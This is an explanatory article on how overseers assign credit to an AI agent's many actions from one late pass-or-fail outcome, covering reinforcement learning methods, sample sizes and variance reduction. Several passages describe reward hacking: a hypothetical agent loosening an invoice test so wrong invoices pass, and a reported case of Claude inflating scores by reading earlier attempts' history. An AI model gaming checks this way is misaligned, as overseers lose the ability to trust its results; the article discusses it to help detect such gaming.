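# How to oversee an AI agent's many actions when one late outcome judges them all

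## What a run, an outcome and credit are

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools. It may read files, run commands, search the web and send messages, and it often takes dozens or hundreds of such actions before anyone can check whether the task succeeded. The check usually gives one verdict, pass or fail, on the whole attempt. People who train agents, deploy them or investigate their mistakes need to know which actions helped and which did harm. Working this out from a late verdict is the credit assignment problem. AI researchers have known of it since 1961, and it gets harder as agents work for longer.

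### The agent loop

At a developer conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). At each turn of the loop, the model reads the task and a record of everything so far, then writes an action, such as a command to list the tables in a database. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result, which researchers call the observation, to the record. The model then reads the longer record and writes its next action. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is finished or time runs out.

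*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the software around a model the harness. It reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a success rate describes the model and harness together. Each action also changes the situation for the next, so mistakes spread. An agent that misreads a date format early on may write thirty otherwise correct commands that rely on the misreading.

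A run is one complete attempt, from the agent's first action to its last. Most research papers call it a trajectory, episode or rollout. The outcome is the single verdict on the run, and it should depend on the state the agent leaves the world in. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The outcome there depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

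Runs are now long enough for this to matter. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and commonly 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) has 32 scenarios drawn from everyday AI use, each made up of one or more tasks. A scenario takes on average 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of work. The wait for a verdict can be far longer than the work. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods.

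Most everyday runs were still much shorter at the start of 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median stretch that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked without human intervention was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The credit problem hardly arises when a person checks in every minute, because they judge the work in small pieces, but it does arise in these longest stretches.

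### An invented case: the billing migration

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its billing system to new software. This example and its numbers are invented. The agent takes 40 actions to inspect the old records, write conversion scripts, copy the data and run tests. Thirty days later, when the first month's billing closes, the invoices either reconcile with the firm's accounts or don't. Half of all runs succeed.

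At action 12, the agent has to convert the dates in the old records, and it uses each of two methods equally often. With one method, 40% of runs succeed, and with the other, 60% do, which gives the overall success rate of 50%. Neither method determines the outcome, because the other 39 actions and chance also affect it.

At action 33, the agent can edit the automated test that checks the migrated invoices. It could, for instance, widen the permitted error so that an invoice with a wrong total still passes. This would improve the test result without correcting any invoices.

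### Reward, policy and credit

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program by scoring what it does, without showing it the right answers. In the standard account, which Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, an agent acts on an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is its current rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities: in this situation, this action 50% of the time. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect. For the 40 actions of the migration that total is

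J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ³⁹r₄₀]

where r₁ is the reward after action 1, E stands for the average over many runs, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When there is only one late verdict, the first 39 rewards are all zero. The last is 1 if the invoices reconcile and 0 if they do not. With γ set to 1, J is simply the chance of success, 0.5.

The formula gives training a target, but it doesn't specify which of the 40 actions to encourage after a success. The crudest method encourages all of them. Four in ten runs that use the worse date conversion still succeed, and each time this method strengthens that conversion.

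Credit is the share of an outcome, good or bad, that one action receives. Pignatelli and colleagues collected half a dozen definitions from the research literature and found that the definitions agree on the informal idea of credit as an action's influence on what happened later. They did not settle on one correct measure. Influence is difficult to measure partly because it depends on which alternative the action is compared with. For example, the better date conversion raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points compared with the worse conversion, but by 10 points compared with whatever the agent would usually do.

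Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, named the problem in 1961. A win or loss at chess results from "a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli and colleagues), and Minsky asked how a learning machine could divide the credit among them. If winning takes a million decisions, the machine could give each a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought that equal shares could work only where the decisions hardly depend on one another, and that machines built that way could solve only weak problems. Allen Newell, another pioneer, had doubted whether "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. He proposed breaking the game into subgoals and rewarding those, and Minsky agreed.

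Minsky also pointed to a failure, a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write computer programs of 64 instructions each. Whenever one of these programs worked, Friedberg's program favoured every instruction in it. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Minsky blamed the way it assigned credit, because instructions work in groups and a good one is useless when combined with the wrong ones. Likewise, in the migration, a script at action 20 may assume a particular date format, so whether it is correct depends on the choice made at action 12.

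The overseer of a single agent has to assign credit across a sequence of many actions that is judged only at the end. "Credit assignment" also refers to related problems, such as deciding which of a neural network's internal parameters to adjust or which member of a team of agents deserves the reward.

### Training, trust and diagnosis

An overseer may want a signal about an agent's actions to train the agent, decide how far to trust it, or learn from a failure, and the signal must meet different requirements for each use.

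Training uses many runs, so it can tolerate a lot of noise. In 1,000 migrations, the agent uses each date conversion about 500 times. About 300 of the runs with the better conversion succeed, compared with 200 of those with the worse one. One run is little evidence of which conversion is better, but the totals make it clear, and if the errors are random, more runs will shrink them. Training can make systematic errors worse, because it reinforces whatever raises the reward. If the reward comes from the automated invoice test, a few early runs in which the agent weakens the test at action 33 will score well, and training will make the agent do that more often.

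To decide how far to trust an agent, an overseer needs its success rate and some idea of the worst cases. Credit for single actions is less important here. If 50 of 100 test migrations succeed, the rate is 50%, give or take 10 points, which is precise enough for many decisions. But the agent is less likely to succeed several times in a row. Anthropic points out that an agent with a 75% success rate succeeds in three straight attempts only 42% of the time. For the billing agent, with its 50% rate, the chance is one in eight. Tests run before release can also create false confidence if they differ from real use. Monitoring live systems shows how the agent actually performs, but only after problems have reached users, and often there is no known right answer to grade against.

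There is also less reason to trust an agent when the evidence comes from the same signal that trained it. Chen and colleagues name this as one of the field's open measurement problems, because the step-by-step signals used to train long-running agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress, and therefore share errors. If training has taught an agent to weaken the invoice test, the agent will look excellent to anyone who judges it by that test.

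Diagnosis means finding out why one run failed, so there is nothing to average over. The migration has failed, the invoices are wrong, and the firm wants to know why. Even if it is well established that the worse conversion lowers the success rate by 20 points, it may not have caused this failure, because 40% of runs with the better conversion also fail. Someone has to look at what happened. Anthropic's staff regularly read the full records of runs for this reason, to see whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. The success rate was useful for the decision about trust, but it is nearly useless for diagnosis. A convincing account of one failure is also weak evidence of how often the agent fails.

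### Stability and resistance to gaming

A signal is stable if it barely changes when someone repeats the run or the grading, which are separate sources of variation. For grading, Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts working independently would reach the same verdict, and warns that language-model graders can give the same work different grades. A fair repeat of the run needs the same policy, the same harness and a clean starting point, because leftover files or cached data from one attempt can change the next.

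The 30-day reconciliation is a very stable grade for a finished migration, because anyone who checks the same accounts again gets the same answer. It is a much less stable grade for action 12. If two runs both use the better conversion, each succeeds with probability 0.6, so their outcomes differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), almost as often as two coin tosses would. Averages over many runs are much steadier, so a signal's stability depends on how much data it is based on.

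A stable signal can still be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected answers such as 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, an error it would have repeated every time. The researcher also found unclear instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

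Gaming, which research papers usually call reward hacking, means raising the measured signal without doing what it is meant to measure. A signal resists gaming if it still tracks real quality after someone has optimised an agent against it, whether through training or selection. For example, a firm that runs ten trial migrations and keeps the one with the best test result also favours any run that weakened the test. A good track record before optimisation is therefore weak evidence that a signal resists gaming. As long as the agent rarely touches the invoice test, an overseer who checks will find that passing it goes along with correct invoices. That match breaks down once the agent is rewarded or chosen for passing.

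Checking for resistance requires a second measure of quality that was not used in the optimisation, such as a careful check of the invoices by hand. Unexpected behaviour is not enough evidence, because it doesn't always inflate the score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude did inflate its score by reading the history that earlier attempts had left behind, which gave it an unfair advantage. But Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that the designers hadn't expected, even though this gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

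A signal can be consistent without being hard to fake, and vice versa. The automated invoice test gives the same result every time on the same data, but the agent can defeat it with one edit. The 30-day reconciliation is much harder to fake, as long as it doesn't rely on the invoice test, but a single result is a very noisy measure of whether the choice at action 12 was good.

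## Measure what one outcome says about one action

Suppose the billing migration has failed. The record shows that the agent used date conversion A at action 12. The overseer knows the two success rates, 60% and 40%, but not which conversion has which, and so starts with even odds that A is the worse one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the belief after the failure:

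P(A is worse | failure) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Here 0.6 is the chance of failure with the worse conversion, 0.4 is the chance of failure with the better one, and 0.5 is the overseer's starting belief that the agent used the worse one. After 40 actions and a 30-day wait, that belief has risen from 50% to 60%.

More runs help, but slowly. Each failure with A, or success with B, multiplies by 1.5 the odds that A is worse, and each opposite result divides them by 1.5. To be 96% sure, the overseer needs eight more results against A than in its favour. If A really is worse, 60% of results count against it and 40% for it, so that gap grows by one every five runs on average. It reaches eight after about 40 runs.

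### How many runs a comparison takes

That calculation assumed the gap was 20 points. An overseer who doesn't know whether the conversions differ has to compare two groups of runs and rule out chance, which takes more data. The usual method fixes two error rates in advance. At 5% significance, the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and at 80% power, it detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time.

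If an alternative succeeds with probability p, its success rate over n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of the two rates add up. To meet both error rates, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors wide, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 60% and 40%, this is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 runs with each conversion. If the alternatives at another action succeed 50% and 55% of the time, it is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 runs with each. The number of runs is divided by the square of the gap between the success rates, so a gap one quarter as large requires roughly 16 times as many runs.

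These figures are optimistic. They assume that the agent uses both alternatives equally often. If it chose one conversion in only 5% of runs, the total would rise from 188 runs to about 990. An overseer who tests all 40 actions at the 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms when no action matters, and guarding against them roughly doubles the 94 runs needed for each alternative. If the agent tends to pick conversion A when the old records are messy, the comparison partly measures the effect of messy records.

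Few actions can have a large effect on the outcome, also. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that the variance of the outcome is the sum of one term for each action and a remainder from luck in the environment. Each action's term is the variance in expected success due to the agent's choice at that action. A pass-or-fail outcome with a 50% success rate has a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At action 12, expected success is 0.4 or 0.6, equally often, so that action's term is 0.01, or 4% of the total. At most 25 of the 40 actions could have terms that large, and only if luck in the environment added no variance.

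Li also derives a limit that an overseer can check using only the agent's action probabilities. If the agent takes an action 95% of the time in a given situation, that action's advantage cannot exceed 5 percentage points in either direction, because the policy's average outcome already comes mostly from that action. The overseer can use this limit to decide which actions aren't worth testing.

Measuring an action's advantage takes many more runs in tasks where any single mistake is fatal. Suppose the agent gets each action right 90% of the time. After a correct action with 28 still to go, only about 5% of runs succeed. By Li's formula, it takes about 1,900 runs from that point to bring the standard error of the action's estimated advantage down to the size of the advantage itself. With 100 actions to go, it takes about 3.8 million. Restarting from the same point doesn't avoid the need for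 so many runs, because the restarted runs rarely succeed either. Mistakes in most office work are easier to recover from, since an agent can notice a bad script and fix it.

### Why training updates get noisier with length

Training doesn't test one action at a time. The usual reinforcement learning method for language models, the policy gradient, works out for each action which change to the model's parameters would make that action more likely. It adds up these changes and multiplies the sum by one number from the outcome:

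update = (outcome − baseline) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₄₀)

Here u₁₂ is the change that would make the choice at action 12 more likely, and the baseline is a reference level such as the average success rate. So a success encourages all 40 actions, and a failure discourages them all.

An action that makes no difference turns up equally often in successes and failures, so its contributions cancel over many runs. They don't cancel in any one run, and because all the actions share the same parameters, the remainder adds noise to what the model learns about action 12. If the contributions are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used this argument to explain why policy gradients struggle with long tasks. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies it to language-model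 agents and lists the assumptions: the outcome is only weakly correlated with any one action, contributions from different turns are roughly uncorrelated, and they are similar in size. An agent that gets stuck and repeats one command ten times breaks the second assumption. The noise can destabilize training as well as slow it. In experiments in *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026), high variance set off a surge in the size of the updates, and training eventually collapsed.

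Zhang says that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is "roughly 100×" worse than in a single-turn task. Whether this is right depends on how noise is measured. Adding 99 irrelevant actions to one that matters multiplies the variance by 100, but the standard deviation by only 10. Signal-to-noise ratios normally use the standard deviation, so the ratio gets 10 times worse. The number of runs needed to average out the noise rises 100 times because it follows the variance, so Zhang's figure is right for the number of runs. The ratio itself could get 100 times worse if all 100 actions mattered equally, because each would then have a tenth of the effect of a single decisive action, on top of the tenfold noise.

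The figure also assumes that only one turn in 100 matters. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a turn critical if the choice made there affects the outcome, and routine if it doesn't. It compares the whole-run update with an ideal one that knows every action's true advantage and so ignores routine turns. The ideal update's signal-to-noise ratio is higher by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ, where ρ is the share of turns that are critical. Leaving constants aside, if one turn in 100 is critical, the factor is 10, and the ideal update needs a hundredth as many runs. If half the turns are critical, the factor is only 1.4, and it needs half as many. Whole-run updates may therefore lose little on long runs in which most choices matter.

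Pernot and Retault tested this in an artificial environment where they could set ρ exactly. Their formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the ratio over a fifty-fold range of ρ. They built the environment to meet their assumptions, so the result confirms the mathematics more than its fit to real agents, whose routine turns are rarely perfectly routine. The formula also gives the maximum benefit. The actual benefit is smaller if the agent almost always does the same thing on routine turns, because those turns then add less noise. Errors in any real model of the advantages also reduce it.

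### One bit per run

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail outcome with success probability p carries

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. If every run fails, it is zero.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that a policy gradient can't learn more about what earns reward from a run than the run's outcome contains. The sum of the changes u₁ to u₄₀ depends only on what the agent did, so someone could calculate it without seeing the outcome. All the new information about the reward comes from the single number that multiplies this sum, and no later calculation can add to it. If each run provides at most one bit, then DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on 5.3 million runs, learned at most about 5.3 million bits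 from its rewards.

Very little of the migration's one bit concerns action 12. Before the failure, the overseer's uncertainty about which conversion is worse is 1 bit. Afterward, the overseer is 60% confident and the uncertainty is 0.971 bits, so the run supplied 0.029 bits. Since each outcome supplies at most one bit, finding the one action out of 40 that caused a failure takes at least six outcomes (log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits), even if each could rule out half of the remaining actions.

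The one-bit limit applies to the verdict, but an overseer who reads the record of the run learns far more. Thinking Machines adds that other training methods could also do this, for instance by teaching the model to predict how its environment will respond.

A little information from the reward can also improve a model substantially. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, points out that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten training steps. The post's explanation is that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, supplies information with every token, but most of it is irrelevant to the task. The reward supplies very little information, but all of it is about success. By the same reasoning, this works only when the model can already nearly do the task.

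### The theorem that outcomes are enough

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from a score for each action, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the length of the run. This contrasts with the arguments so far, which suggest that a score for each action should be worth far more than one verdict at the end.

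They start with n finished runs and only the total reward for each. They then search for a rule that scores single actions so that the scores in each run add up as closely as possible to that run's total. Any algorithm that needs step scores can use the fitted ones. The theorem limits the error when these scores predict how well a new policy will do:

error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is now the number of actions in a run, |R| is the number of scoring rules under consideration, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor."

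C measures coverage, or how well the old runs represent what the new policy will do. It is the largest ratio, across all combinations of situation and action, of how often the new policy gets there to how often the old one did. Suppose a task has 40 either-or choices, the old policy tosses a coin at each, and the new policy always picks the better option. The new policy makes each good choice twice as often as the old one, so C is 2, and the theorem uses that number. A cruder analysis that compared whole runs would use 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, because the old policy produces the new policy's exact sequence once in that many attempts.

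The hard part of the proof is ruling out errors that cancel. The fitted scores might overrate a choice at action 12 by 0.3 and underrate one at action 20 by 0.3, and the total would still be right. But if many runs reach the same situation at action 16 by different routes, what happens next depends only on that situation, so runs with and without the overrated choice go on to the same mix of later actions. The second error then can't reliably offset the first, and some totals come out visibly wrong. For the totals to be right, the error built up by the time a run reaches a situation must be nearly the same for every route there, at least in situations the old policy often reaches. Situations where this fails are rare under the old policy and at most C times as common under the new one. Linking all the actions this way introduces a factor that is a power of H, whereas the whole-run comparison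 could introduce an exponential one.

The argument works only if different runs reach the same situation, and with language-model agents they rarely do. The agent's situation normally includes the whole record so far, so two runs that differ at action 1 never reach the same situation afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model writes token by token and its state contains all the earlier text, coverage of single steps is essentially coverage of whole runs. The same reasoning applies to an agent that keeps its full record, and in the example C goes back up to a trillion. An overseer could describe the situation more coarsely, say by the contents of the database, but that is valid only if the description captures everything that affects what happens next, including what the agent remembers.

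The polynomial factor is a problem even with good coverage. The error grows as H^(3/2), so the number of runs needed to keep it fixed grows as H³, and doubling the length of a run multiplies that number by eight. For 40 actions, C = 2 and an error of 0.05, leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the bound is 2 × 64,000 / 0.0025, or about 51 million runs. Without the H³ it would be 800. A firm that waits 30 days for each verdict cannot collect 51 million of them. The bound is a guarantee, though, and the true requirement may be far smaller. Jia and colleagues leave removing such factors to later work.

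The theorem also assumes that the runs already exist. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study an agent that gathers its own data as it learns. They prove a similar guarantee, again with a factor of H³, but they also construct a problem with only two actions per run in which the reward depends on d features of the situation and action. In that problem, an agent learning from outcomes needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d, while one learning from step scores needs a number that grows only as d². The statistical case for learning from outcomes is therefore strongest when someone already has runs that cover what a good policy would do.

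### Subtracting luck without bias

An overseer can also remove some of the noise without collecting more runs, most simply by using the baseline in the update formula. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time. With no baseline, each success multiplies the changes by 1 and each failure by 0, so the average square of the multiplier is 0.9. With a baseline of 0.9, the multipliers become 0.1 and −0.9, and their average square falls to 0.09. The expected update stays the same because raising the probability of one action lowers the others by the same total. The changes therefore average to zero over the policy's choices, and they still do when multiplied by a constant such as the baseline. The baseline must not depend on the action it helps to judge. In practice, training often uses the average outcome of a group of runs at the same task.

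A baseline is a constant. A control variate extends the idea to something that varies from run to run and has a known average. If v is the outcome, w the other quantity and ω its true average, the corrected outcome is

v − c(w − ω)

The correction averages zero, so it adds no bias. With the best choice of c, it multiplies the variance by 1 − Corr², where Corr is the correlation between v and w. Suppose half of all migrations involve messy records and succeed 30% of the time, while the clean half succeed 70%. The correlation is then 0.4, so correcting for messiness removes 16% of the variance. After the correction, a success counts as 0.8 on clean records and 1.2 on messy ones.

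Poker researchers have taken this much further, because luck with the cards can hide a large difference in skill. In one contest, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was barely statistically significant. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that corrects for every random event with known probabilities. It needs a value function, a formula or model that estimates how well a player will do from a given position. When the dealer turns a card, AIVAT takes the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come up, subtracts the value of the one that did, and adds the difference to the player's result. A lucky card therefore lowers the corrected result. If a player's strategy is available, AIVAT treats that player's random choices in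 the same way and also averages over the other hands that the player might have held.

Each correction averages zero because the probabilities are correct, so a poor value function reduces the variance less but adds no bias. In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 68%, from 25.96 chips per hand to 8.10, so the same precision takes less than a tenth as many hands. Correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation by only 18%.

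To do the same, the overseer of an AI agent would need the probability of each action the agent might have taken. The model computes a probability for every token it writes, but it can word the same action in many ways, so the overseer might have to sample its next action many times and count how often each action appears. Knowing these probabilities can make the estimate much more precise. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reanalysed 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus. The uncorrected results had a standard error of 88 thousandths of the standard forced bet per hand. Pluribus's developers, who had its action probabilities, had used AIVAT to reduce this to 25. An earlier method that uses only the probabilities of the cards reduced it to 85.

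The overseer would also need probabilities for events outside the agent. The overseer can set how often a simulated server fails in a test environment, but nobody knows how often real servers fail on the open web. The overseer therefore can't remove the effect of this kind of luck from the measurement.

Finally, the overseer needs a value function that estimates the chance of success after each possible action, and must settle on it before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm instead tuned the value function on the same hands they were evaluating, and "proved" both that each of 14 players had won and that each had lost, with overwhelming statistical significance both times.

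At action 12, the correction subtracts 0.1 after the better conversion and adds 0.1 after the worse one, which removes only 4% of the variance. A tenfold reduction in sample size, like the one in poker, would require corrections that together remove 90%. To compare the two conversions, the overseer would leave action 12 uncorrected and correct everything else. If those corrections removed 90% of the remaining variance, about ten runs with each conversion would give as precise a comparison as 94 runs with each would give without corrections.

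AIVAT gives an unbiased estimate of how well the agent does on average, but the correction at a single action is only the value function's estimate of that action's advantage. If that estimate is wrong, the average loses some precision, but anyone who reads the correction as credit for the action will credit it wrongly. Burch and colleagues stress that players can't improve their expected score by adapting their play to an unbiased estimator. The agent can still tamper with how the outcome is measured, though. If the verdict on the migration relies on the automated invoice test, and the agent weakens that test at action 33, subtracting luck produces a more precise estimate of how often the agent passes the weakened test.

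## Divide the outcome among actions by comparing runs

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that takes its baseline from a group of runs at the same task. Each run's advantage is its outcome minus the group's average. GRPO assigns that number to every token in the run, and therefore to every action. Researchers have since proposed many ways to credit actions within a run differently using only outcomes and ordinary runs, without replaying a run from the middle or training a separate model to grade steps.

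### One number for forty actions

Suppose the billing agent attempts the migration eight times and succeeds once. The group's average reward is 0.125, so each of the 40 actions in the successful run gets 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each action in the seven failures gets −0.125. If the agent used the worse date conversion in the successful run, or spent ten actions on a script it then threw away, those actions get +0.875 too. If four of the eight runs succeed, the average is 0.5, and each action in the same successful run gets only +0.5, although the agent did nothing differently. If all eight runs fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

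The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns +0.875 into about +2.65 and +0.5 into +1.0. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, warn that this division gives very easy and very hard tasks disproportionately large updates, which can make training less stable on long tasks. They also tested a version without it.

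GRPO favours the better date conversion on average, but often not in a single group. If four of the eight runs use each conversion, the better one has more successes in 59% of groups, the same number in 23%, and fewer in 17%, where the update makes the worse conversion more likely. According to Zhang, one result of such noise is that agents trained with run-level credit settle into repeating the same actions, such as one tool call with the same inputs. The paper on the training system RAGEN calls this the "echo trap".

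### Estimate the chance of success along the way

An older approach uses a value function, V, to estimate after every action how much reward the policy will go on to earn. With a single pass-or-fail verdict, that is the chance of success. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, build their credit from the change in this estimate:

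δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at action t, sₜ is the situation before the action, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation after it. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. In the migration, the chance of success is 0.5 before action 12 and 0.6 after the better conversion, so with γ set to 1 that choice gets a credit of +0.1, even if the run later fails. If the agent repeats the run and makes the same choice, it gets the same credit, so the credit is far more stable than the outcome.

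The weakness is that nobody knows the true V. A neural network has to learn it from finished runs, and if the network is wrong, so is the credit. Generalised advantage estimation lets the trainer decide how far to rely on the network. It adds up the later changes as well, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

If λ is 0, only the immediate change counts. If λ and γ are both 1, each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the outcome minus V(sₜ). This credit is correct on average however inaccurate the network is, but it is as noisy as the outcome. Values of λ in between reduce the noise but add some bias. With λ at 0.95, the change at action 40 counts for 24% of its full size in the credit for action 12. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, because bias can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

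In their experiments, simulated robots learned to run and to stand up, using networks with a little over 10,000 parameters. For a language model, the value function is usually a second model about the same size as the agent. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the reward typically arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every earlier token.

Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, the standard algorithm that uses a learned value function. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores through text commands, in up to 50 actions. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a suitable item among 1.1 million products. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO succeeded on 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks and GRPO on 72.8%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO reached 80.4%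 and GRPO 77.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The value function therefore clearly hurt the small model's performance but made little difference for the larger one.

### Move the reward to where the prediction changed

*RUDDER* (2018) also uses a prediction of the final result, but trains a network to make it from the whole record of the run so far. Each action's credit is the prediction after it minus the prediction before it. Training then uses these differences as immediate rewards, so the agent no longer has to learn from a delayed reward.

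This helps most when the delay is long. A test with an adjustable delay, repeated over 100 trials, compared RUDDER with Monte Carlo learning, which averages complete outcomes, and Q-learning, which passes estimates back one action at a time. With a delay of 10 steps, Monte Carlo learning took about 3 times as long as RUDDER, and Q-learning about 19 times as long. With a delay of 35 steps, Monte Carlo learning took about 13 times as long and Q-learning about 100 times as long, while RUDDER's learning time rose by less than a tenth.

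*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later versions. One is the score-fitting procedure Jia and colleagues analysed in their theorem. Another gives every action an equal share of the outcome, the rule Minsky criticised. A third fits the outcome using random subsets of a run's actions, which takes less computation than using all of them and is less crude than equal shares.

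Value functions and RUDDER both credit an action for revealing information about the outcome as well as for changing it. Suppose again that migrations with clean records succeed 70% of the time and those with messy records 30%. When the agent opens the records at action 1 and finds them clean, the estimated chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so opening them gets +0.2 even though they were already clean. Over many runs the good and bad surprises cancel out, so training can tolerate them, but someone who wants to know why one migration failed could easily mistake them for causes.

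### Compare actions taken in the same situation

Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, avoids a learned model by comparing actions the agent took from the same state. It collects a group of eight runs, as GRPO does, then finds where the environment was in exactly the same state, such as the same page of search results. For each action the agent took there, it calculates the later reward, discounted by γ for every action in between, and subtracts the average for that state. It adds this local advantage to the run's GRPO advantage.

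In one of the paper's examples, a WebShop agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. In another run, the agent moves on to the next page and never finds the item. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the purchase comes four actions after the wrong click and two after the right one. The wrong click then gets 0.9⁴ = 0.66, the right click gets 0.9² = 0.81, and the move to the next page gets 0. Subtracting their average of 0.49 gives local advantages of +0.17, +0.32 and −0.49. The ranking is correct, but the wrong click still has a positive advantage. It scores lower than the right click only because of the discount, which always gives more credit to the later action.

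The local comparison adds nothing if all the runs pass through a state once and at the same point. If all eight migrations reach action 12 in the same state, the average there is the group's average, so GiGPO's local comparison gives the same number as GRPO, apart from discounting. The local comparison adds information when runs loop or diverge. Suppose four of eight runs succeed, but only three reach a certain state at action 20, and two of those three succeed. The local baseline is then 0.67 instead of 0.5, so later actions get less credit for a success that was already likely.

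Feng and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and averaged the results over three training runs. With the smaller model, GiGPO without the division by the standard deviation beat GRPO by 13.3 points on ALFWorld and 10.6 on WebShop. The gains with the larger model were 12.6 and 9.1 points. GiGPO's additional calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step. Performance dropped substantially when they removed either the local or the run-level advantage.

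GiGPO depends on states repeating exactly. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states occurred more than once, and early in training many of the repeats came from invalid actions and loops. The migration would have few exact repeats, since a different timestamp or script name is enough to make two states differ. If no states repeat, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead, but two states that look alike could still differ in something that affects the result.

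### Ask which actions success makes more likely

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned the usual question around. A value function estimates how likely success is after an action. They ask how likely the action was, given that the run succeeded, and compare this with how often the policy takes the action anyway:

ρ = P(action | situation, success) / P(action | situation)

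The billing agent uses the better conversion in 50% of all runs but in 60% of successful ones, so the ratio ρ is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. For the worse conversion, ρ is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. An action that makes no difference is as common in successful runs as in all runs, so its ρ is 1. Multiplying the reward for a success by ρ therefore gives more credit to the actions that helped.

*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the hindsight probability is usually unknown and must be estimated. One can train a model to guess the action from the situation before it and a later one, but *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to do this efficiently with limited data as an open question. By Bayes' rule, ρ equals the success rate after the action divided by the overall success rate, here 0.6 / 0.5, so estimating it from outcomes alone takes about as many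 runs as comparing the success rates directly. Hindsight saves runs only if the estimate comes from some other source of knowledge.

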